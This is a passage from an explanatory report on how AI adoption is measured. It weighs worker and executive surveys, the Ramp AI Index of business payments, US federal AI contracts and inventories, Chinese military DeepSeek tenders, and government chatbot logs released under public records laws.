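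Allen suspects that executives now feel pressure to report AI use, which would make their figures too high. Allen cites their greater optimism about productivity as possible evidence, but says the question needs more research. Executives who wanted to impress a central bank could also have claimed that AI had already made their firms more productive, but 89% reported no effect, which is evidence against a large bias.

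Workers may instead hide their use, for fear of looking lazy or dishonest. The best evidence comes from students. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. Asking about peers, which psychologists call indirect questioning, is meant to get more honest answers because they don't reflect on the person answering. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says about 60% admitted using AI themselves, while the figure for their peers was almost 90%. The most common answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, compared with a median of four to five days for their peers.

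As KQED notes, the students may have overestimated how much their peers use AI, so dishonesty may not explain all of the 30-point gap. Students also have more reason than most workers to hide their use, since it can count as cheating. If American workers underreported by as much, the true rate in late 2025 would have been about 71%, well above the 54% of employment at firms whose executives reported using language models. That is possible, but it would require an enormous amount of use that executives didn't know about.

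Workers may also be more willing to say they use AI when their employer encourages it. Bick and colleagues found that differences in employer encouragement, together with the mix of workers and firms, statistically account for nearly all of the gap in reported AI use between the United States and Europe. Encouragement probably increases actual use, but if it also makes workers more willing to report it, the real gap is smaller than the surveys show.

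Faulty recall could make the figures too high or too low. It should have little effect on whether people report using AI at all, but more on how many hours they report. Separate surveys give similar estimates of time. In *Firm Data on AI*, US employees report about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week, close to the 5.2% that Bick and colleagues found. But if people tend to misjudge short periods of use in the same direction, both estimates would be too high or both too low.

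Comparing survey answers with usage logs tests self-reports more directly. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) describes a study at Microsoft that asked product managers how often they used generative AI and collected telemetry for the 731 who agreed to share it. A survey linked to usage data for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, allows a similar comparison. Neither group resembles the general workforce. People who agree to share their logs may also answer more carefully, so such studies could make self-reports look more accurate than they usually are.

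Comparing national surveys with other people's chat logs is a weaker test. Bick and colleagues compared the tasks that workers said they used AI for with the tasks in conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The correlation between any two of these four sources was below 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up 22% of use in the survey and 46 to 61% in the logs. But the logs also differ from each other, and the programs that sort chats into tasks tend to choose generic tasks such as editing, so the low correlations are not good evidence that workers misremember how they used AI.

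Surveys undercount AI use by both workers and firms when people don't recognise what they use as AI. Bick and colleagues give the example of the AI summaries above Google's search results, and treat their own estimates as a lower bound for this reason. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives spell checking and autocomplete as further examples. How much use the surveys miss is unknown. If software companies label more features as AI, people who already use those features may start to answer "yes", and the surveys would show growth even if the way people work hadn't changed.

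## Business payments for AI in the Ramp AI Index

Payment records do not depend on what people remember or recognise as AI. Ramp, which supplies companies with corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes the best-known measure of this kind, the Ramp AI Index. Each month it reports the share of Ramp's US customers that paid for an AI product. That share was 55.9% in September 2026 (Ramp, 2026), and Ramp's lead economist put it at 56.8% in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The Census Bureau's rate for late September and early October was 24.6%. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of business that uses Ramp.

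### From a payment to an adoption rate

The index counts a firm as an AI adopter if it pays for any AI product during the month, so a firm with one $20 chatbot subscription counts the same as one that spends $100,000 on API access.

To apply this rule, Ramp has to work out what each payment was for. Card networks give sellers a category code, but Stevens (2026), Ramp's director of applied science, writes in *Payrolls to Prompts* that these codes are not enough to identify sellers consistently. Ramp instead matches each payment to its own database of merchants. It also uses software to read the individual lines on the receipts and bills that customers upload, because a payment to a company such as Google could be for advertising, storage or AI. Including bills matters because bank transfers made up 66% of all spending in Stevens's data.

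AI spending in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) includes large language models, coding agents, API tokens, image and video generators, AI search tools, and rented computing power for running models.

The classification can make a big difference to a single vendor's figures. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reported in May that 34.4% of Ramp's customers had paid Anthropic in April. A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced changes to its method and reported that Anthropic's share had risen 2.5 points to 41%. That implies 38.5% for April, about four points more than Ramp first published. The overall rate for September 2025 changed less, from the 43.9% Ramp originally published to the 43.8% implied by the current series. Presumably most of the newly identified Anthropic customers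 were already paying another AI company.

### Who is in the sample, and what it shows

The index covered about 30,000 businesses in early 2025 and now covers more than 85,000, equivalent to about 1.5% of US employers. All of them are Ramp customers, so they are not a random sample. Each business counts once in the headline rate. In *How Ramp data works*, Ramp acknowledges that most US firms are smaller than its typical customer. It publishes separate rates by size and sector so that researchers can apply their own weights.

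| Group | Share paying for AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% |
| Retail | 49.9% |
| Construction | 43.2% |
| Health care | 42.5% |
| Accommodation and food | 33.0% |
| 100 or more employees | 65.7% |
| 25 to 99 employees | 62.5% |
| 1 to 24 employees | 50.0% |

The overall rate was 44.8% in October 2025, stayed flat in November and passed 50% in April 2026. It rose 12 percentage points over the year to October 2026. Month-to-month changes are less reliable. TechInformed (2026) reported 56% for July, but Ramp now gives 55.2% for August, a month when it said adoption was still growing. Ramp must have either revised the July figure or used a slightly different definition for it.

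The table also shows that differences in firm size explain little of the gap with the Census. If every US business paid for AI at the same rate as Ramp's smallest customers, the national rate would be 50.0%, 5.9 points below Ramp's headline figure. Reweighting by the seven sectors could not close the gap either, because the lowest sector rate is 33.0%. But the smallest size class is broad. In Kharazian and colleagues' data, firms with fewer than ten workers adopted AI at about a third of the rate of firms with 250 or more, so the rate among the very smallest businesses may be well below 50%.

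### The dispute over the Census figure

Ramp criticized the Census Bureau's old question partly because the official rate of AI use had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years, which Ramp considered implausible given how much the technology had improved. *How we built The Ramp AI Index* (Ramp, 2025) also objected that asking about producing "goods and services" forced respondents to draw an arbitrary line, for example when deciding whether a sales chatbot or a programmer's use of AI counted. Payments, by contrast, show what a business bought.

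The Bureau's test interviews and the jump in the Census rate after the question was reworded support this complaint, but they don't show that Ramp's figure is accurate for the whole country. In December 2025, with the new question in place, the Census rate was 18% and Ramp's was 46.6%, a gap of about 29 points. By autumn 2026 the gap had grown to 31 points.

The usual objection to the index is that Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, which Ramp called "a fair criticism" in 2025. Ramp now describes its customers as fast-growing and "tech-forward", although software startups make up less than 10% of them. Kharazian and colleagues found that, before adopting AI, adopters had typically grown by 6.0% in a year, compared with 1.6% for firms that did not adopt it, and 34% of adopters had venture capital funding, compared with 9.5% of the others. This suggests that a sample with too many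 fast-growing firms will also contain too many AI adopters, even if its mix of firm sizes and industries is representative.

Data from the bank Chase are a good test of Ramp's figure because they also measure payments, but for different customers. Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026) found that about 16% of the bank's small-business customers paid for AI with a Chase business credit card in July 2026, less than a third of Ramp's rate for the same month. Coverage explains part of the difference. The Chase figure excludes bank transfers and other companies' cards. It also excludes businesses with less than two years of account history, and newer businesses tend to adopt AI sooner.

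JPMorganChase's earlier study, *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026), covers payments from Chase business accounts and uses a broader definition of AI, with more than 500 tools. It found that 17.7% of small businesses, and 26.1% of those with employees, had paid for AI at least once by December 2025. Ramp's 46.6% was for payments in December alone, so the gap would be even wider if both figures covered the same period.

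JPMorganChase notes that its 17.7% is very close to the Census rate, but the match is partly a coincidence. The 17.7% includes firms without employees and counts any firm that has ever paid for AI, while the Census rate covers only employers and recent use. Chase's 26.1% for employers is a better comparison, and it is above the Census rate. Some of these firms may have stopped paying, but Chase also misses firms that use only free tools. The Chase results are therefore consistent with a Census undercount, though a much smaller one than a comparison with Ramp would suggest.

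Ramp also argues that other businesses will eventually use AI as its customers do. Kharazian's own November analysis gives a reason to doubt this forecast, since it finds that AI spending is failing to spread beyond technology, finance and technical services.

### "More than half of all businesses"

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis recently added Ramp's figures to FRED, its public database of economic statistics. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) introduced them, citing the Ramp index to state that "more than half of all businesses" had paid for an AI product or service as of September.

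The sample supports only a narrower statement, that more than half of the US businesses that use Ramp paid for AI that month. If Ramp had chosen the 85,000 businesses at random, the sampling error would be only about a third of a percentage point. But a larger sample of Ramp customers wouldn't be any more like other firms, and the Chase data point to a national rate well below half.

The data series in FRED have a more accurate name, "Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Ramp Businesses". The blog post cautions that free tools and AI features in other software would make the true rate of AI use higher. It refers readers to the notes under the graphs for how well Ramp's customers represent US businesses. Ramp's own wording also varies. Its index page refers to "U.S. businesses on Ramp", but in its commentary on the August results, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp wrote that 43.8%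 of "U.S. businesses" had paid Anthropic.

### What payments miss and what they overcount

Free accounts are probably the largest source of AI use that the index misses. In a July 2026 Chase survey of about 700 small-business owners, 83% said they used AI and 44% said they used it daily, but only about 16% of Chase's customers had paid for AI by card. The difference suggests that many small businesses use AI without buying it separately. It doesn't measure free use alone, because the survey included owners who don't bank with Chase and counted AI features inside other software.

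AI that comes with office software is hard to detect in payment data for a similar reason. Ramp found that only 4.3% of its customers paid Google for AI in December 2025, but warned that it was probably undercounting those that got Gemini, Google's chatbot, through their Google Workspace plans. Stevens left Google, Meta and Microsoft out of *Payrolls to Prompts* because it was hard to tell which payments to them were for AI.

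The Ramp AI Index can miss AI that a company buys through its cloud provider. One invoice may cover storage, servers and AI, and Ramp can separate the AI only if the invoice itemises it. Ramp builds the index from corporate cards, invoices and bank transfers, so it can also miss a chatbot that an employee pays for with a personal card and claims back. Ramp also doesn't see what a company buys with cards from another provider.

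A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers makes no payment to an AI company, though renting access to such a model does leave a payment record. In August 2026, 3.6% of Ramp's customers paid platforms that offer open-weight models. These platforms also sell access to closed models, so the share using open-weight models this way is probably lower.

Annual subscriptions can distort the monthly adoption rate. Under Ramp's stated rule, a firm that pays for a full year of an AI product in January would count as an adopter only in January and in any other month when it bought another AI product.

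The index also overcounts adoption by including firms that pay for AI but don't use it. Such firms may be rare, since Chatterji and colleagues found very few ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces without messages. Unused seats within a company are probably more common, but they raise its spending without inflating the adoption rate, as long as someone there uses AI.

The index also counts a single employee's brief experiment as adoption by the firm. To exclude such cases, Kharazian and colleagues required at least $100 of AI spending in each of three consecutive months. Of the 21,559 firms in their main sample, 26% met this standard. They had to drop some firms that adopted AI early, which lowered this share, so it isn't directly comparable with the index. It still shows how much the result depends on the threshold.

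Ramp concludes that its index probably underestimates AI adoption. This is likely true of its own customers, since businesses seem much more likely to use AI without paying for it separately than to pay for it and never use it. For US businesses as a whole, the index probably overestimates adoption, because the upward bias from Ramp's unusual customers is likely larger than this undercount.

### When higher spending means more use

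Payment data also show how much firms spend, which varies enormously. Ramp ranks the firms that pay for AI by monthly spending per employee and publishes the median for the whole group, for the top 10% and for the top 1%:

| Firms paying for AI | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | $15.70 | $16.32 |
| Top 10% | $813 | $801 |
| Top 1% | $9,568 | About $10,200 |

A basic AI subscription typically costs $20 to $30 a month, according to JPMorganChase. At $20, the median firm's spending in October would cover subscriptions for about four in five of its employees, if the firm bought nothing else.

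Total spending is even more concentrated. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, although Ramp's data cover only its own customers. Suppose one firm in a hundred spends $80,000 a month and the other 99 spend $20,000 between them. A 10% increase by the large spender raises the total by 8%, while a 10% increase by all the others raises it by only 2%. Growth in total spending can therefore come almost entirely from a few firms, so the adoption rate and median spending are better signs of whether use is spreading.

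Spending per employee can overstate how much employees use AI, because a small software company may buy millions of tokens to run a product for its customers. Ramp's data by department suggest that automated use is growing. In October, customer support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks customer-service chatbots may be the reason. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%.

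Prices complicate the picture further. For tokens, spending breaks down as:

spending = number of firms buying × tokens per firm × average price per token

Ramp tracks tokens for a smaller group of customers that use its software for managing token costs. Between the week ending 25 September and the week ending 23 October 2026, their spending on tokens rose by 8.9% and the number of tokens rose by 37.1%. The average price per token therefore fell by about 21%, and measuring only spending would have missed most of the growth in the number of tokens. This group includes more technology firms than the main index, so other businesses may have increased their use less.

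Spending can also rise without any increase in use if firms switch to more expensive models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Subscription spending, however, may stay the same even when a worker goes from one message a week to a hundred a day.

How much a firm spends on AI may be a better indicator of AI's effects than whether it spends anything. Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's records to employment data and found that firms in the top third for early AI spending per employee had about 10% more staff over the two years after adoption than similar firms that had not yet adopted. Firms that spent less showed no significant change. AI spending may not have caused the difference, because the heavy spenders' employment already differed from that of the comparison firms in 3 of the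 11 months tested before adoption. Funding could also explain it, since a startup that has just raised money might hire staff and buy AI at the same time.

Short-term changes among the highest spenders need particular caution. Ramp first reported that spending per employee among the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August 2026, from $7,976 in July to $7,205, and discussed price cuts and summer holidays as possible reasons. A month later, it revised the August figure to $8,568, which was higher than the July figure it had first reported. Ramp had warned that the numbers could change as late transactions arrived.

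## Government contracts and AI inventories

Governments publish many of their contracts, so researchers can look for public purchases of AI without relying on data from a company like Ramp. US federal agencies must also publish inventories of how they use AI. Both sources show what public bodies want to do with AI, often before anyone there has used it. They are much worse at showing how many officials use AI, or how often.

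### Finding AI in contract records

US agencies report their contracts to a public database, listing each contract's supplier, value and product code, along with a short description. Researchers pick out the contracts that look like AI purchases and add up their values. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the data service Bloomberg Government identified these contracts using product codes and more than 100 keywords. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, counted only contracts whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

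A language model can also sort the contracts. For the World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026), GPT-5 classified 6.1 million contracts from around the world, and the resulting dataset contains 17,865 AI contracts, or 0.3% of the total. Because so few contracts concern AI, even a low error rate can distort the count. If GPT-5 wrongly labelled one in every thousand of the other contracts as AI, about 6,100 of the 17,865 would be errors.

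Totals for the United States vary widely. Denford and his co-authors found 1,743 AI contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, on which agencies had obligated (legally committed) $7.2 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts AI contracts and similar agreements at $810 million in 2024. At that rate, the total over the same 30 months would be about $2 billion. Spending may have risen steeply in 2025, but the methods also differ. Stanford counts only money that agencies committed after AI first appeared in a project's records, so an old contract that later added AI does not inflate the totals for earlier years.

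Stanford also gives a much larger total of $20.5 billion for 2013 to 2024. About 78% of that is grants, mainly from the health department and the National Science Foundation. A grant to a university for AI research does not show that the agency paying for it uses AI.

The largest figures are usually the maximum that agencies could spend. Denford and colleagues put the potential value of the contracts they studied at $91.8 billion, which assumes that agencies use every option and place every possible order. The agencies had committed less than 8% of that amount. In Europe, public bodies often sign framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for several years of orders, and the records rarely show how much they then spent. Stanford's figure of $3.7 billion for European AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 therefore can't be compared with its American figure.

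Growth rates need similar care. Denford and colleagues' newest batch has 3.6 times as many contracts as the one before, but it covers 30 months rather than 20. The monthly average rose from about 24 contracts to 58, a factor of 2.4. That figure is also uncertain, because they report 489 contracts in total for the earlier batch but 657 for the Defense Department alone.

Vague contract descriptions cause other errors. Purchasing officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that contracts describe the result the agency wants and may never mention the technology. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) reports that officials did not know that ID.me, a company with an IRS contract to verify taxpayers' identities, used AI to do it. A keyword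 search can miss such contracts, and it can also overcount by including the full value of a large computing contract in which AI plays a small part.

Searching by supplier can also miss AI purchases, because federal agencies have mostly bought commercial software through resellers. The supplier on a contract for Google's Gemini, for example, may be a distributor such as Carahsoft.

AI added to existing software may leave no separate record. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) explains that the federal rules for buying AI exclude AI embedded in common commercial products that have substantial purposes other than AI. If the maker of an agency's word processor adds an AI assistant, thousands of staff could start using AI under a contract that nobody would classify as an AI purchase.

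### ChatGPT for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that agencies could each have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 under its wider OneGov programme (GSA, 2025). MeriTalk reports that each participating agency would get one year of access, plus 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the previous price was $191 per user per year (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*).

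For an agency with 1,000 users, the annual cost fell from $191,000 to $1, whether or not anyone used ChatGPT more. An agency with 100,000 users would also pay $1, so use could no longer be inferred from the value of the contract.

Google and Anthropic offered similar deals, with prices as low as 47 cents per agency, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, and a GSA official said this had made AI available to about 3.4 million people across government. At a dollar each, 120 orders would cost $120, so anyone tracking federal AI use by spending would have missed a large expansion of access. The 3.4 million figure counts people who had access to AI, whether or not they used it. OpenAI reported more than a million government users, but that figure includes state and local governments.

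The three deals were due to end on 30 September 2026, and in August there was still no public plan for what would follow. GSA then announced a new 27-month agreement with OpenAI, starting on 1 October. Agencies pay for the tokens they use, at a 50% discount, with no access fee and no minimum order. Under Google's terms, customers would have to renew at a per-user price. The Trump administration had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

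Each pricing model makes spending a measure of something different:

| Terms for ChatGPT | Cost for 1,000 users | What spending depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025: $191 per user per year | $191,000 a year | Number of accounts |
| From August 2025: $1 per agency | $1 for the year | Number of agencies |
| From October 2026: half price per token | Varies | Amount of use and price per token |

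Federal spending on ChatGPT will probably jump in late 2026 even if use stays the same, so the jump would not be evidence of a surge in adoption. After that, changes in spending should follow use much more closely than before. Some of the spending may still be hard to find, because agencies can also order through resellers and cloud marketplaces.

### The rules for federal inventories

An inventory lists uses of AI rather than payments, so it doesn't depend on price. An executive order by President Trump in December 2020 first required agencies to publish one, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Agencies must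 list use cases that are in development, in a pilot, in operation or recently retired.

An agency can report each of 20 common AI uses just once, on a separate list, however many of its offices use AI that way. These uses include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code, transcribing meetings and unlocking a phone by face recognition. They cover most of what office workers do with chatbots, so the individual entries leave out much of the everyday use of AI in government.

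Besides the exemptions for defence, intelligence and national security, agencies can leave most basic or applied research out of their inventories. They can also withhold an entry from the public version if disclosure would conflict with the law, though not to avoid embarrassment. In June 2025, 65 of the IRS's 126 active use cases were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

### From 710 entries to 3,611

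The public inventories contained 710 use cases for 2023 and more than 3,600 for 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). News reports give different figures for the growth from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 to 3,611. But several agencies had missed the 2024 deadline, and FedScoop reported that the updated list for that year has 2,133 entries. Measured from the updated list, the increase was 69%.

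Changes in reporting account for part of the 69%. NASA, which had started to include research and development projects, went from 18 entries to 425. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that, according to a spokeswoman, there had been no major change in how the agency used AI. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%.

Earlier growth figures have a similar problem. The government-wide total tripled from 2023 to 2024, probably in part because more agencies reported. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed 11 agencies over the same period and found that their entries rose 94%, from 571 to 1,110. Tracking a fixed group of agencies measures growth better, although NASA's example shows that even a single agency's figures may not be comparable from year to year.

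### What auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 20 agencies' early inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. The rules have become clearer since, but recent audits still find large gaps.

The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024. Its first appeared in March 2026 with seven entries, none close to full implementation (MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026)). Someone who counted the missing inventories as zeros could mistake the start of the agency's reporting for the start of its work on AI.

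GAO found problems in 62 entries in the IRS's AI inventory. Over a quarter of the use cases stated no expected benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or stage of development. The inventory also omitted the identity checks by ID.me and several AI tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The officials responsible knew about the inventory but did not realise that it covered AI from contractors. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts.

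GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS has an AI system that helps choose tax returns to audit. It built the system for research, and two other business units now use it for enforcement. The IRS listed this as one entry because the goal was similar each time, while GAO thought it should be three. Neither count is obviously wrong, but the choice changes the inventory's total.

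Differences between agencies are larger still. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI, sometimes several times, while others left them out. Some also listed the same tool separately for each office.

### Entries are not users

An inventory may give one line to a chatbot that 10,000 employees can use and one line to a prototype that three engineers are testing. NASA's 425 entries therefore don't show that its staff use AI more than staff at an agency with 30 entries. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 use cases across the government, but that figure would be the same whether each involved five people or five thousand.

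The number of entries can fall while use rises. Suppose an agency retires ten specialised tools, each with 20 users, and adopts one chatbot that 5,000 people use. Its inventory would shrink from ten active entries to one, or to none if people used the chatbot only for tasks on the list of 20 common uses.

A few published figures come closer to counting people. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees each. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a separate spreadsheet of estimated licence numbers. These figures measure access, so they don't show how many employees use the tools.

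### Chinese military tenders for DeepSeek

China's military publishes requests for suppliers on an online procurement platform. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, searched it for notices about AI and found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly asked for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, so even 100 such documents would be about one in 45,000 of the notices from that period. That proportion is a poor measure of the importance of AI, since an army also has to buy food, fuel and buildings.

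Some of the tenders led to contracts, most of which went to private companies. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi, all for AI hardware. It builds its computers mainly on Huawei chips. A search for payments to DeepSeek would have missed these purchases, because the military bought from companies that build on DeepSeek's models.

Reuters also reviewed procurement notices but could not verify all the tenders in the study, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. However, separate research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supports the main finding. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes the center's review of Chinese military requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

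A military unit's tender for a DeepSeek-based tool to summarise reports is good evidence that the unit wanted such a tool on that date and was seeking a supplier. An award notice shows that a company won the contract. Neither document shows that the company delivered the tool, that it worked, or that any officer used it.

CSET's studies use requests and award notices for different purposes. *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* treats thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 as evidence of the Chinese military's priorities and ambitions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* uses 2,857 award notices from the same two years to identify the suppliers.

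Cheung and Lau had to look beyond tenders for evidence of actual use. A senior engineer at a military aircraft institute told Chinese media that his team was using DeepSeek. Chinese police were mostly running pilots and used DeepSeek mainly for basic tasks such as drafting documents. The study describes adoption overall as "nascent", a more modest conclusion than its title might suggest.

Tenders can also understate use. DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so a unit that already has suitable computers can download one without buying anything. Secret purchases may never appear on a public platform, and a search for DeepSeek would miss tenders for an unspecified language model.

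### How AI reaches city governments

Purchasing records are probably least complete for local government. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed city employees and found that cities often get AI without going through the conventional purchasing process. That process creates documents when a city publishes its requirements, scores the bids and signs a contract, but a free trial or a new feature in existing software may create none.

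Even among formal purchases, some are harder to find than others. Some of the cities had to put every contract to a city council vote, while others could buy without a vote. A researcher searching council records might therefore find an AI system in only one of two cities that bought it. The interviews show that a city with no AI contracts may well be using AI, but they can't be used to estimate what share of cities' AI bypasses formal purchasing.

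Contracts and inventories also miss AI tools that staff use without their organisation's approval. In a Thomson Reuters survey that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals reported using such tools.

### Contracts and inventories as early evidence

Atkinson and O'Bryan argue that procurement disclosures measure formal adoption better than day-to-day use. This is partly because a public body usually has to plan and buy a system before its staff can use it. Where the stage is known, nearly 60% of the use cases in the 2025 federal inventories were pilots or not yet deployed. About 9% of all entries had been retired, which leaves roughly a third in operation. The total is therefore about three times the number of current uses, but the undeployed entries are useful for anticipating what agencies might be doing with AI in a year or two.

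Many of these plans will fail. In June 2025 the IRS inventory included at least six projects to extract data from paper tax forms and two to modernise old computer code. By September the IRS had retired four of the eight. This failure rate is probably higher than usual, since the IRS had paused its IT modernisation projects and GAO had picked these eight because they overlapped. Still, a forecast that assumes every planned system will go into use would be much too high.

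Contracts are most useful where inventories are missing. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory, but it signed 1,319 of the 1,743 AI contracts that Denford and colleagues found, accounting for 98.9% of their total potential value. These records can show which military offices are seeking AI, for what purpose and from whom, months or years before any other public evidence appears. To find out whether officials then use it, researchers need other data, such as chatbot logs or traces of AI in published government documents.

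## Government chatbot logs and staff trials

A chatbot log records what an official typed and what the chatbot replied, which gives outsiders about the closest view they can get of how an institution uses AI. American journalists and researchers have obtained thousands of these conversations under public records laws. British government departments have published usage statistics from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, along with staff's own reports of how much time it saved them.

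### Asking for the chats

Public records laws let anyone request documents about a public body's work. Washington State Archives, in *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024), told agencies that prompts and replies are both public records if they relate to public business. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* reaches the same conclusion for North Carolina.

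A request usually names the people, tools and dates it covers. The newsletter foiaday, for example, has asked for all of an employee's ChatGPT and Copilot histories, including work-related sessions on personal devices. The public body can export chats from a workspace it manages, but for a personal account it usually depends on the employee to hand them over. Requesters often can't tell how thorough the search was. Terse (2023), in *ChatGPT chat history (Kent Police Department)*, asked a police department in Washington State how it had searched, because other departments had generally needed more than a day.

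Two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, requested ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen Washington cities and received thousands of pages. According to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025), most of the chats were mundane requests for social media posts, speeches, grant applications and replies to residents' emails. The reporters could also compare the chats with what the cities sent out. In a letter from the mayor of Bellingham supporting a Native American tribe's grant application, about half of the sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. The reporters concentrated on the two cities that had answered fastest and most fully, so their findings may not be typical even of the cities they asked.

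### What GovChat found

*GovChat*, a 2026 study, used public records requests to build the first research collection of government chatbot logs. The collection contains 3,216 chat threads dated 2023 to 2026, from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. The researchers also catalogued chatbot deployments by 53 federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments.

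The catalogue covers far more of the government than the logs do, but like the federal inventories, it counts deployments rather than the employees who use them. The study also relied on press releases, which are more likely to mention a launch than a cancellation.

The researchers sorted the threads by purpose. About 20% (651) were for policy analysis, 16% (508) for contracting and 10% (319) for public outreach. The rest included office work such as drafting emails. They also found that 19% of the legal citations the chatbots generated were wrong. No survey of adoption could have shown this, but the figure doesn't show how many errors officials caught before using the text.

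Government logs differ from the public chat collections that researchers often study. The Allen Institute for AI collected WildChat through two free online chatbots, whose users first had to agree that the institute might publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat came from a model demonstration and a site for comparing chatbots between April and August 2023, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat's users are anonymous and that heavy users dominate it. Researchers can't tell which WildChat users, if any, were officials at work. Every GovChat thread comes from a known jurisdiction, so researchers can look for the contract or policy that a chat helped to produce.

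Officials didn't volunteer their chats for research, so the collection avoids self-selection bias. But it is biased in another way, because it includes only chats that a government kept, found and agreed to release.

### Whose chats are missing

The journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments in autumn 2026, asking for chats that officials had used in writing laws. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that some governments refused, many were still searching in late November, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Only Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, supplied a full ChatGPT history, of 1,974 sessions over nearly three years.

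Other public bodies have refused to release their chatbot logs. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) reports that the US housing department withheld prompts and replies it had used in making policy, citing an exemption for internal deliberations. Colorado Springs gave a similar reason for withholding its mayor's chats. As of September 2026, no court had published a ruling on whether such refusals are lawful.

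Pennsylvania's open records office largely accepted the same argument in February 2026, after a broadcaster requested ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen state agencies. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that the state released a single chat. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused a request for its staff's ChatGPT logs 12 days after receiving it (*Records of interactions with ChatGPT*, 2025).

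These refusals probably distort the picture of what officials use AI for. If governments withhold chats about undecided policy and release chats about newsletters, policy analysis makes up a larger share of actual use than its 20% share of GovChat. Requests can cause the opposite error. Hsieh asked only about lawmaking, so a collection built from his requests would overrepresent it.

Some logs may no longer exist. The Washington Public Ports Association advises its members to treat chatbot logs as public records, but compares them to records with minimal retention value, which agencies need not keep for long. CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026) lists questions California agencies still face, including whether they must keep employees' prompts and whether they could find them if asked.

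A government's reply that it holds no chatbot logs is also weak evidence that nobody uses AI. In response to one request, the Scottish Government said it held no ministers' chats because ministers had confirmed they did not use language models for government business, so its answer relies on the ministers' own accounts.

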